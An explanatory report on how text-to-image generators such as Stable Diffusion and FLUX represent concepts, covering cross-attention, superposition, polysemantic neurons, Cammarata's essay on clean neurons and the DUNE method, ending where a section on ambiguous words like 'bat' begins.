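# How image generators represent concepts: why a prompt word is not stored in one place

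## What happens inside an image generator when the prompt says "penguin"

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Two well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, which became public in 2022, and FLUX, from the company Black Forest Labs. Both are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training on captioned images. The network learns to draw penguins through this training, without a programmer specifying what a penguin looks like. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, have tried to find out which parts of the network represent a penguin.

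Experiments on several image generators indicate that a concept such as "penguin" is a pattern over many neurons, layers and generation steps, and that most of those neurons also take part in other concepts. This makes penguins, or a living artist's style, harder to remove than if each sat in one spot that an engineer could switch off without affecting the rest. Following the prompt "a penguin on a glacier" through the generator shows how this works.

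### From the prompt to the picture

The prompt first goes through a text encoder, a separate network that was trained earlier and stays fixed while the image generator learns. The encoder cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector, an ordered list of numbers, per token. The vector for "penguin" has 768 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The larger SDXL model joins the outputs of two encoders to get 2,048 entries (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). Stable Diffusion 3 uses three encoders, and its generator receives 154 vectors of 4,096 entries each, plus one "pooled" vector that coarsely summarizes the whole prompt (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*). Encoders also mix information between words, so the vector for "glacier" in the same prompt can already contain information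 about the penguin.

The picture starts as noise in a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and the generator works on this instead of on pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which Stable Diffusion uses. A pair of networks, together called an autoencoder, compresses pictures into latents and turns latents back into pictures. In Stable Diffusion 3, the latent is eight times smaller than the picture along each side, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture corresponds to a 128 by 128 grid of cells, with 16 numbers in each.

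During training the program takes the latent of a real image, mixes in a random amount of noise, and adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at estimating that noise. Rombach and colleagues minimize

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ the noisy latent, $t$ the noise level, $\tau(y)$ the text vectors and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate. A caption that mentions a penguin makes the estimate easier, since some of the dark and pale blotches are then more likely to be bird than noise. Nothing else in training ties the word to the shape.

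To draw something new, the program fills a latent with random noise, runs the network, removes part of the estimated noise, and feeds the result back in. Each pass is called a denoising step. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use the same loop but estimate the difference between the noise and the clean latent instead of the noise alone. Podell and colleagues used 50 steps for their sample pictures. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) used four with FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX. After the last step, the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

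The word reaches the picture through cross-attention, the operation by which image positions read information from the prompt's tokens. Each position in the grid produces a vector called a query, and each token produces a key and a value. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

with $Q$ from the image, $K$ and $V$ from the text, and $d$ the length of a query. The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each query matches each key, and the softmax turns one position's scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

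Suppose that, at a position where a beak might go, the scores after the division are 3 for "penguin", 1 for "glacier" and 0 for each of the three small words. The shares are then about 0.78 for "penguin", 0.11 for "glacier" and 0.04 for each small word. The position receives a blend of the five value vectors in those proportions, mostly penguin with some glacier. The same weight matrices compute queries, keys and values for every word in every prompt, so only the numbers passing through this operation are specific to penguins.

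### U-Nets, joint transformers and coarse-to-fine generators

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and SDXL denoise with a U-Net. Its layers shrink the grid in stages and then enlarge it, while skip connections carry detail straight from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Cross-attention happens at several of these resolutions. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts the original Stable Diffusion at about 860 million weights in the U-Net and 123 million in the text encoder. SDXL's U-Net has 2.6 billion weights, with no attention blocks at the finest resolution, two at the next, and ten at the coarsest.

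Schaerf (2025) points out in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* that a U-Net's skip connections carry some of the information around the narrow middle of the U. The middle therefore doesn't hold the whole picture in compact form, unlike the narrowest layer in older kinds of generator.

Newer generators have mostly dropped the U-Net. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes the multimodal diffusion transformer, the design that Esser and colleagues introduced with Stable Diffusion 3, as what modern models adopt. It cuts the latent into patches of two by two cells and treats each patch as a token, like the tokens of the prompt. Text and image tokens keep separate weights, but for the attention operation they form one sequence:

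$$K = [K_{\text{text}}; K_{\text{image}}], \qquad V = [V_{\text{text}}; V_{\text{image}}].$$

A patch can therefore draw on the word "penguin", on the other patches, or on both, and the "penguin" token can draw on the patches. A U-Net uses the same text vectors at every layer, but in the joint design, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) emphasizes, the text vectors change from block to block. Anyone looking for the concept at the "penguin" position some way into the network will therefore find a vector that differs from the encoder's output and may contain traces of the half-formed picture.

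FLUX.1 has 19 "double-stream" blocks of this kind, followed by 38 "single-stream" blocks that process text and image tokens with shared weights. For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, Mazur and colleagues count 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. According to *FLUX.1 Kontext*, the developers' own account (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the program discards the text tokens at the end and decodes only the image tokens. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks, all double-stream, 13 of which have an extra attention operation among image tokens only.

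A third family of generators does no denoising. Infinity, for example, predicts a very coarse version of the picture, then predicts corrections at successively finer scales. It uses ten scales for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels in the experiments reported in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). For such a generator, *when* the penguin appears is a matter of scale rather than noise level.

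### Neurons, activations and directions

A trained model uses the same weights for every picture, but its activations change from picture to picture. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input, at one position and one step. While the model draws a bicycle, it still contains the weights that help it draw penguins, but it doesn't produce the penguin activations.

In a transformer every position has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. The attention layers move information between positions. The MLP layers (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on one position at a time. Leaving out some rescaling, an MLP layer computes

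$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are weight matrices, the $b$ terms are constants learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A neuron is one coordinate of the output of $\sigma$. This is the strict definition used in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, which have the same kinds of layers. Some researchers call any coordinate of any activation a neuron.

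By the sizing rule of Esser and colleagues, a model with 38 blocks has a residual stream of 2,432 entries and 9,728 neurons in each MLP layer. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each image neuron takes a value at 4,096 positions at every step, which makes 204,800 values over 50 steps. Someone who says that a neuron "fires for penguins" hasn't specified where in the picture or at which steps it fires.

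A direction is a vector in the space of possible activations. The dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, measures how strongly an activation points along a direction of length 1. Adding a multiple of a concept's direction to an activation puts more of that concept into it. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with a 1 in one entry and 0 everywhere else. There is some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful, because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and features that share a neuron can interfere with each other there. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream. Rotating all its axes and adjusting the weights to match should leave the model's behavior unchanged, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything.

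### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

Writers on interpretability often confuse three terms, and Gurnee and colleagues proposed a schema to separate them. Polysemanticity is a property of a neuron that seems to represent several unrelated concepts. A distributed representation is a property of a feature (a unit of meaning) that the model represents with a combination of neurons, which may be two to five neurons or most of a layer. Superposition is a property of a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they interfere.

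An example with two neurons shows that the first two can occur without the third. Suppose "penguin" is the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "glacier" is the direction (0.8, −0.6). Each neuron's value is measured relative to its average, so −0.6 means "less than usual". Without this adjustment, a value of −0.6 would be unrealistic, because the usual nonlinearities output values that are at most slightly negative. The dot product of the directions is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, so they are perpendicular.

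If a patch has penguin at strength 2 and glacier at strength 1, its activation is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1). Reading along the penguin direction recovers the exact penguin strength, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and reading along the glacier direction recovers the exact glacier strength, 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.

Yet both neurons respond to both concepts. Each concept is distributed, each neuron is polysemantic, and there is no superposition, because two features occupy two dimensions. (Penguins and glaciers do turn up together, so a strict reader may want a less related pair. Gurnee and colleagues concede that what counts as "unrelated" is a subjective call, and the arithmetic is the same for penguins and tax forms.)

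The example also shows why editing a neuron is not the same as editing a direction. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the activation to (0, 1), which weakens the penguin reading from 2 to 0.8 without removing it and changes the glacier reading from 1 to −0.6. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) instead leaves (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the penguin reading to 0 and keeps the glacier reading at 1.

Superposition begins when a third concept has to share the same two dimensions. If "bicycle" gets the direction (1, 0), its dot product with the penguin direction is 0.6, so a patch containing only a bicycle gives a penguin reading of 0.6. Such errors are tolerable if the concepts rarely occur together, which is roughly why superposition arises.

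Real networks contain such mixtures. In small language models, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each fire for the phrase "social security" and for many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they checked. They also describe a hypothetical case in which one neuron represents both a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels, and neither feature uses any other neuron. This would be superposition with a polysemantic neuron but no distribution across neurons. So finding a neuron that responds to both penguins and something unrelated is not enough to establish superposition, which requires showing that there are more features than neurons. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, are one attempt to find the features.

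### Four meanings of "where is it stored?"

The question "where is the penguin stored?" hides at least four others:

1. Which weights produce it?
2. Which activations carry it while a given picture forms?
3. Where can an observer read it out?
4. Where does a change alter the picture?

The questions of which weights matter for "penguin" and which activations carry it can have different answers. A transformer applies the same MLP weights to every image position and the same network at every step, so an activation can carry the penguin at the lower left in step 6, but a weight isn't tied to any position or step. Some of the weights that matter are outside the image generator, in the text encoder, which learned its vector for "penguin" before the generator's training began.

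A layer can also hold information that is hard to read out. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, trained diffusion transformers and tested each layer by using its activations to match corresponding points in two photographs. Performance rises toward the middle layers and then falls. They argue that the later layers still hold the information about content, but that it is obscured by another signal the network adds to predict noise.

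They also set the outputs of the early MLP layers to zero. The network's prediction error rose from 0.3852 to 0.4176, but point-matching improved. This is partly due to their test, which compares raw activations without a trained decoder. Still, a layer's output can help the network predict while making it harder to match points using the activations.

How well information can be read from an activation may not match how much that activation affects the output. The clearest example comes from a much simpler network than an image generator. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. They copied the middle-layer activation of one shape from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture, at a place where that same shape already stood. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2, although a linear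 classifier could recover the count from such activations only poorly. In the last layers, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time, but copying the shape's activation did not change the answer. Their explanation, that attention has finished collecting the count by then, is tentative. The mismatch held across the 20 picture pairs they tried, though these were toy images and the network only counts shapes.

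Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case, in which single neurons respond almost only to French text. Silencing one of these neurons raised the prediction error on French by 8% on average in a model with 70 million weights, but by 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. An observer could still identify French text from one neuron in the larger model, but the model hardly depended on that neuron.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) tested both reading and changing the activations of a current image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a language model to answer questions about the finished picture from these activations. At step 6 of 28, its answers were already more accurate than those of a vision model given the blurry picture decoded at that step. Success proves that the activations contain the information,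 but they note that failure proves little, because the language model may just be bad at extracting it.

They then used the reader to rank 1,375 components of the network by their estimated effect on an attribute such as door color or main subject. These components were attention heads (split by whether they draw on text or image tokens), attention biases, and whole MLP layers. Next, they generated pictures from pairs of prompts that differed only in that attribute, and swapped the outputs of the top-ranked components between the two runs at every step.

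| Components swapped | Top-ranked: attribute changed | Random: attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 13% |

Although 32 components are only about 2% of the 1,375, they don't necessarily amount to one location, because a single component can be a whole MLP layer with thousands of neurons. The result also comes from one generator, and a language model judged success. The location shifts during generation, too. The prompt's tokens contribute less at later steps, and Mazur and colleagues find the same shift from text to image in FLUX.

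Schaerf swapped whole layers between two images while they were being generated and found that no single layer determined the entire image. Some layers controlled layout, others content, and others color and surface texture. Their positions in the network varied between models.

The places where edits are effective also affect other concepts. In Infinity, Jiang and colleagues picked out the 5% of sites (combinations of layer, scale and position) where a concept's words had the most influence, and fed those sites neutral wording instead. When the target was violence, the number of flagged outputs from 4,703 prompts fell from 1,282 to 251. But pictures for ordinary captions also got worse, and their FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, rose from 29 to 46. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Yamamoto and colleagues found that the MLP layer of the first block ranked high for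 every attribute at every step they examined. An edit there that turns a red door blue therefore changes a part of the model that also helps determine the main subject.

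## The cat-and-car neuron: why one neuron responds to unrelated things

The most famous polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It belongs to InceptionV1, a network that assigns photographs to categories such as "tabby cat" rather than generating images from prompts. Much of what researchers have assumed about polysemantic neurons in other networks comes from InceptionV1, because early interpretability work concentrated on it.

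The network's neurons are harder to understand in deeper layers. Many in the early layers have an obvious job, such as detecting curves. When researchers first looked at the last layer, almost none of its neurons had an obvious job, according to Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the AI company Goodfire, was one of those researchers.

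A single neuron that responds to unrelated things could be an accident of training, but one circuit (a group of connected neurons in successive layers) seemed to show that the mixing served a purpose. Cammarata and Chris Olah found it in InceptionV1 in 2019 and presented it with colleagues in *Zoom In* (2020). A car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise responded to dogs. The researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

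If networks do this routinely, researchers can't find out what a layer represents by looking at its neurons one at a time. The layer could represent cars even though no single neuron responded specifically to them. Many researchers concluded this and turned to sparse autoencoders and other tools that separate the concepts mixed together in a layer.

### Fitting three features into two dimensions

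This kind of packing is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when it happens. The network receives a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, squeezes it into a shorter list $h$ of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is one feature's direction, $b$ is a list of learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with 0. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is:

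$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The features are synthetic. Each one is absent with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. When $S$ is close to 1, the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely present. Penguins are sparse in photographs, since most photographs don't contain one.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer must represent penguin, glacier and taxi. Suppose also that their directions are 120 degrees apart, with penguin at (1, 0), glacier at (−0.5, 0.866) and taxi at (−0.5, −0.866), and that $b$ is zero. Any two directions have a dot product of −0.5.

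A picture with only a penguin gives $h$ = (1, 0). The readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. So the network recovers the penguin exactly, and by symmetry it does the same for a lone glacier or a lone taxi.

A penguin on a glacier is harder because the picture has two features, whose directions add up to $h$ = (0.5, 0.866). The penguin reading is 0.5, the glacier reading is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.866 × 0.866 = 0.5, and the taxi reading is −1, which becomes 0. The right two features are present in the output, but at half their strength. If a taxi is parked on the ice as well, the three directions cancel to (0, 0) and all three readings are 0, as they would be for an empty picture.

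The value of this arrangement depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose all three matter equally, each is present with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a present feature always has strength 1. The network could instead give penguin and glacier a dimension each and drop the taxi. Its best output for the taxi would then be the constant $p$, with an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle's squared error is 0 when one feature is present, 0.5 when two are, and 3 when all three are, which averages to $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$.

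The two errors are equal at $p = 1/3$. If each feature appears in 5% of pictures, the triangle gives an error of about 0.004, and dropping the taxi gives about 0.048. If each appears in half of them, the triangle gives 0.56 and dropping the taxi gives 0.25. Sharing adds little error when features are rare because they rarely appear in the same picture.

Elhage and colleagues explain why the ReLU matters. Without it, the loss behaves like

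$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is a penalty for overlap, and because of the square, negative overlap costs as much as positive overlap. A network with this loss never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, and with a single feature present at full strength, the overlap penalty becomes

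$$\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2,$$

so a dot product of −0.5 costs nothing. A slightly negative $b$ can also cancel small positive overlaps. As features become sparser, pictures with one feature or none dominate the average, and the cheap cases are the ones that count.

Their trained networks behaved this way. Given five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a smaller setup with two features and one dimension, the switch between dropping a feature and sharing the dimension was abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

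A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold far more features than neurons if slight interference between features is acceptable.

This proves that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but not that the dog neurons in InceptionV1 held a car feature in superposition. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far their results generalize to real networks. In their basic setup, features occur independently, so none is more closely related to one than to another. This matters in the later dispute because a real network that runs short of neurons can also let one neuron cover several *similar* things.

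### Mixed neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to unrelated things even when a layer has more dimensions than it needs. The simplest cause is that the features' directions don't line up with the neurons, as with penguin and glacier in the earlier two-neuron example. Elhage and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity in an MLP layer makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

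Compositional codes, which represent an object as a combination of features, are another cause. Suppose one neuron detects black-and-white patterns, another detects bird shapes, and the network represents a penguin by activating both. The first neuron will also respond to zebras, soccer balls and pedestrian crossings. Its responses look unrelated to an observer who has only a list of object names, because the list has no word for the one feature the neuron detects.

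The cat-and-car neuron may be a case of this. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about Cammarata's essay, reports that he now believes the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the network would tell cats from cars using other neurons that detect features such as fur or headlights.

A network can also encode features nonlinearly. For example, a neuron could take the value 1 for penguins and 2 for taxis, so that no direction represents either one. A neuron in the next layer can detect taxis with a threshold, but detecting penguins takes two neurons and a further layer to combine them. Elhage and colleagues suspect that networks mostly avoid such codes because they take extra layers to read, whereas a single neuron in the next layer can respond to a feature represented as a direction.

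Whether the V-shape neuron is polysemantic depends on how we define a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and use the third, which defines a feature as a property that would reliably have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They regard "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as a mixture. This definition makes the question testable in principle. The V shape is a single feature if larger versions of the network keep a neuron for it, and a mixture of two if they instead have separate neurons for cat faces and car fronts.

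### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata argues in his essay that he and others misread the car-and-dog circuit too. He says the car isn't hidden in the combination of dog neurons, because no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the connection to ordinary generalization and composition. *Zoom In* showed only this one example, and Cammarata never saw another and knows of no other published one.

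His experiments on the last layer are more persuasive. He added architectural improvements to InceptionV1 that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were then easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained, because the new model was no bigger. He attributes it to architectural problems in the original network, which made the later layers overflow, and says weak tools made it look worse than it was.

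He also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small ones, neurons covered broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. One neuron responded to many kinds of car, and in the larger versions it split into several neurons for specific cars. The small network has fewer neurons than there are kinds of car, but its grouping still makes sense. Cammarata and the defenders of superposition can agree that networks run short of neurons, but they disagree about whether a network then groups things by similarity or more or less arbitrarily.

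Cammarata proposes that the neurons that still look mixed result from a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, then to things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself". Someone who examined only the finished neuron would see no link between "iy" and the phrase, which doesn't contain those letters together. Cammarata says he retrained the original InceptionV1, followed its least legible neurons, and found that they were also expanding into adjacent concepts.

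This rests largely on one researcher's judgment of which neurons are easy to interpret, and Cammarata himself calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University said it amounts to little more than a hunch and leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the essay was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability.

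Potts's objection is about evidence, and more evidence can resolve it. Hilton's objection would stand even if Cammarata were right about every neuron, because a person could label all the neurons in a model and still not know how they jointly produce an answer. Cammarata concedes part of this, telling MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

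### Evidence from language models

The essay makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. He counts the two signs separately because a neuron in many current language models multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strong in either direction. He warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single job.

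Clean poles are compatible with superposition, as the triangle of penguin, glacier and taxi shows. The layer's first neuron has the value 1 for a penguin and −0.5 for a glacier or a taxi. Its second has 0 for a penguin, 0.866 for a glacier and −0.866 for a taxi. Three of the four poles therefore represent exactly one feature each, although the layer holds three features in two dimensions. A high share of clean poles makes neurons easier to label, but you can't infer from it how many features share a layer.

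In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied the measurements that the essay lacked. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many alternative MLP layers called experts. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, the model's loss (its prediction error) rose by only 2.9%.

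To see what the strong activations do, they then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode, or one that affects the model far more than the others. For example, a Colorado neuron has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They admit that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well it predicted the neuron's behavior. Given the description, a judge model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, and a description as vague as "places in the American West" would probably do well for the Colorado neuron. In a harder test, the researchers silenced a neuron and put back the activations that its description predicted.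 This repaired 73% of the maximum damage the method could repair.

Within weeks, a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token. The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models they tested, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

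The reply also gives reasons to doubt the headline figure. Tigges and colleagues left one always-active expert out of their count. When it is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. In two other models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used. The reply shows that a single token depends on a great many neurons, but it contains no claim that individual neurons are hard to describe.

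A third study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, interprets a neuron by what it contributes instead of what activates it. In a transformer, a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, and the study interprets this vector by the words it makes the model more likely to produce. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the Bible, so it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. But in both cases it makes the name "John" more likely, because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Bible question concerns the John of the fourth Gospel.

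They report that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron could still contribute one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative.

To make a model get a fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons, most of which represented concepts related to the fact. So facts are spread over many neurons, but ones that a person can interpret. Someone could find a sensible label for every neuron involved and still be unable to point to one that holds the fact. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

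These findings don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons of the MLP layers, at least in well-trained models that use most of their capacity. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains, and that the residual stream needs compression much more. Linsefors also cites empirical results from VPD, a method that breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, in which the MLP layers had fewer active subcomponents than neurons.

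A 38-block image generator, sized by the rule given earlier, has about 370,000 neurons that all add their vectors to the same 2,432 numbers in the stream. That is 152 neurons for every dimension, so their output directions would have to overlap even if each neuron had one clear meaning.

### How DUNE splits a mixed unit

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), short for "disentangling units with no error", presents a method for vision networks that splits a mixed unit without changing what the network computes. Like two earlier studies, it assumes that if a unit responds to both dogs and violins, different upstream neurons are responsible in the two cases.

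In a made-up example, a unit takes input from three upstream neurons, for fur, strings and brightness, with weights 2, 2 and 1. On a patch of dog, the upstream values are (3, 0, 1), so the contributions are 6, 0 and 1 and the unit's value is 7. On a patch of violin, the upstream values are (0, 3, 1), so the contributions are 0, 6 and 1 and the unit's value is again 7. We can therefore tell the two patches apart from the contributions, but not from the unit's value.

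DUNE collects the patches that activate a unit most strongly, computes the contributions for each, and groups patches with similar contributions, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance. It then replaces the unit with one subunit per group. If an upstream neuron clearly matters more to one group, DUNE assigns its whole weight to that group's subunit. It divides the weights of shared neurons among the subunits. In this example, the dog subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 0.5) and the violin subunit gets (0, 2, 0.5). On the dog patch they produce 6.5 and 0.5, which add up to 7 as before. Because the subunits' weights always sum to the original weights, the rest of the network receives exactly the same numbers.

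Bağcı and colleagues applied this to the last layer of DINOv2, a vision network that turns images into general-purpose descriptions and, like InceptionV1, doesn't generate images. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 units. The examples they show range from units that stay whole to one that splits into eight. They scored a unit's coherence by how similar the network's own representations of its 100 most activating images are. On a scale of 0 to 100, coherence rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the subunits. Splitting the weights at random did much worse, so the gain doesn't come merely from having more units.

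| Method | Coherence | Activity predicted from one concept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| Best SAE on coherence | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| Best SAE on prediction | 51.6 | 33.0 | 81.3% |
| DUNE subunits | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |

The prediction column gives the correlation, times 100, between a unit's real activity and the activity expected if it responded to a single named concept. DUNE scores highest, but its correlation of 0.34 is still weak. A subunit's top images may all show violins while its moderate activations depend on something else.

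I don't think the split of 673 units contradicts Cammarata, because DUNE uses the word "neuron" differently from this report. DUNE's units are the outputs of the MLP layer's second weight matrix, and each is a weighted sum of 3,072 neurons in this report's strict sense.

 

Such outputs go into the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no particular reason to be meaningful. They would seem to respond to unrelated things even if each of the 3,072 neurons feeding into them responded to only one concept. DUNE also doesn't test for superposition, because it analyzes each unit separately and subunits of different units may represent the same concept.

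The split does help with targeted edits. Bağcı and colleagues had a captioning model describe photographs after they silenced the subunits that most supported answering "yes" to a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" They scored each method by multiplying the share of target objects that vanished from the captions by the share of other objects that stayed. DUNE scored highest, with 38.9 out of 100, which is about the score for removing 62% of the targets and keeping 62% of the other objects. For one photograph of a rainy street, silencing the car subunits removed the windshield and the intersection from the caption along with the car.

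### Carrying the evidence over to image generators

InceptionV1, DINOv2 and the Qwen models don't generate images, so these counts of clean neurons don't apply directly to Stable Diffusion or FLUX. Newer image generators resemble these models most closely, because their transformer blocks contain MLP layers of the same general kind as a language model's. It's reasonable to expect many clean neurons in those layers and a crowded residual stream between the layers.

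Generators also have a source of mixing that recognizers and language models lack. The same neuron operates at every denoising step, on near-pure noise at the start and on an almost finished picture at the end. It might help place a large dark shape early on and sharpen feathers later. A researcher who pooled all the steps would find the neuron polysemantic, even if it looked clean at any single step.

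Knowing why a neuron is shared helps a good deal with interpreting a network but much less with editing it. If a generator had a neuron for the V shape in cat faces and car fronts, knowing about the V would explain why the neuron responds to both, but switching it off to remove cats would still damage the cars. Recursive generalization would cause a similar problem among related concepts, because a penguin neuron that had extended to similar birds might also help draw puffins.

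Even if each neuron responded to only one feature, the penguin would not be stored in one place. The facts that Shone and Dunlap traced were spread over many neurons with sensible labels, and a generator could likewise spread a penguin over neurons for black-and-white plumage, upright posture, flippers and ice. If Cammarata is right about generators too, researchers could read those features directly from the network; otherwise, they would first have to separate them with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

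## The word "bat": several meanings in one text vector

A word's vector can mix several concepts before the image generator's own neurons process it. The text encoder has to return a vector for "bat" even if the prompt doesn't make clear whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. In 2022 Royi Rassin and colleagues reported that for such prompts, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew a flying animal and a baseball bat in the same picture.

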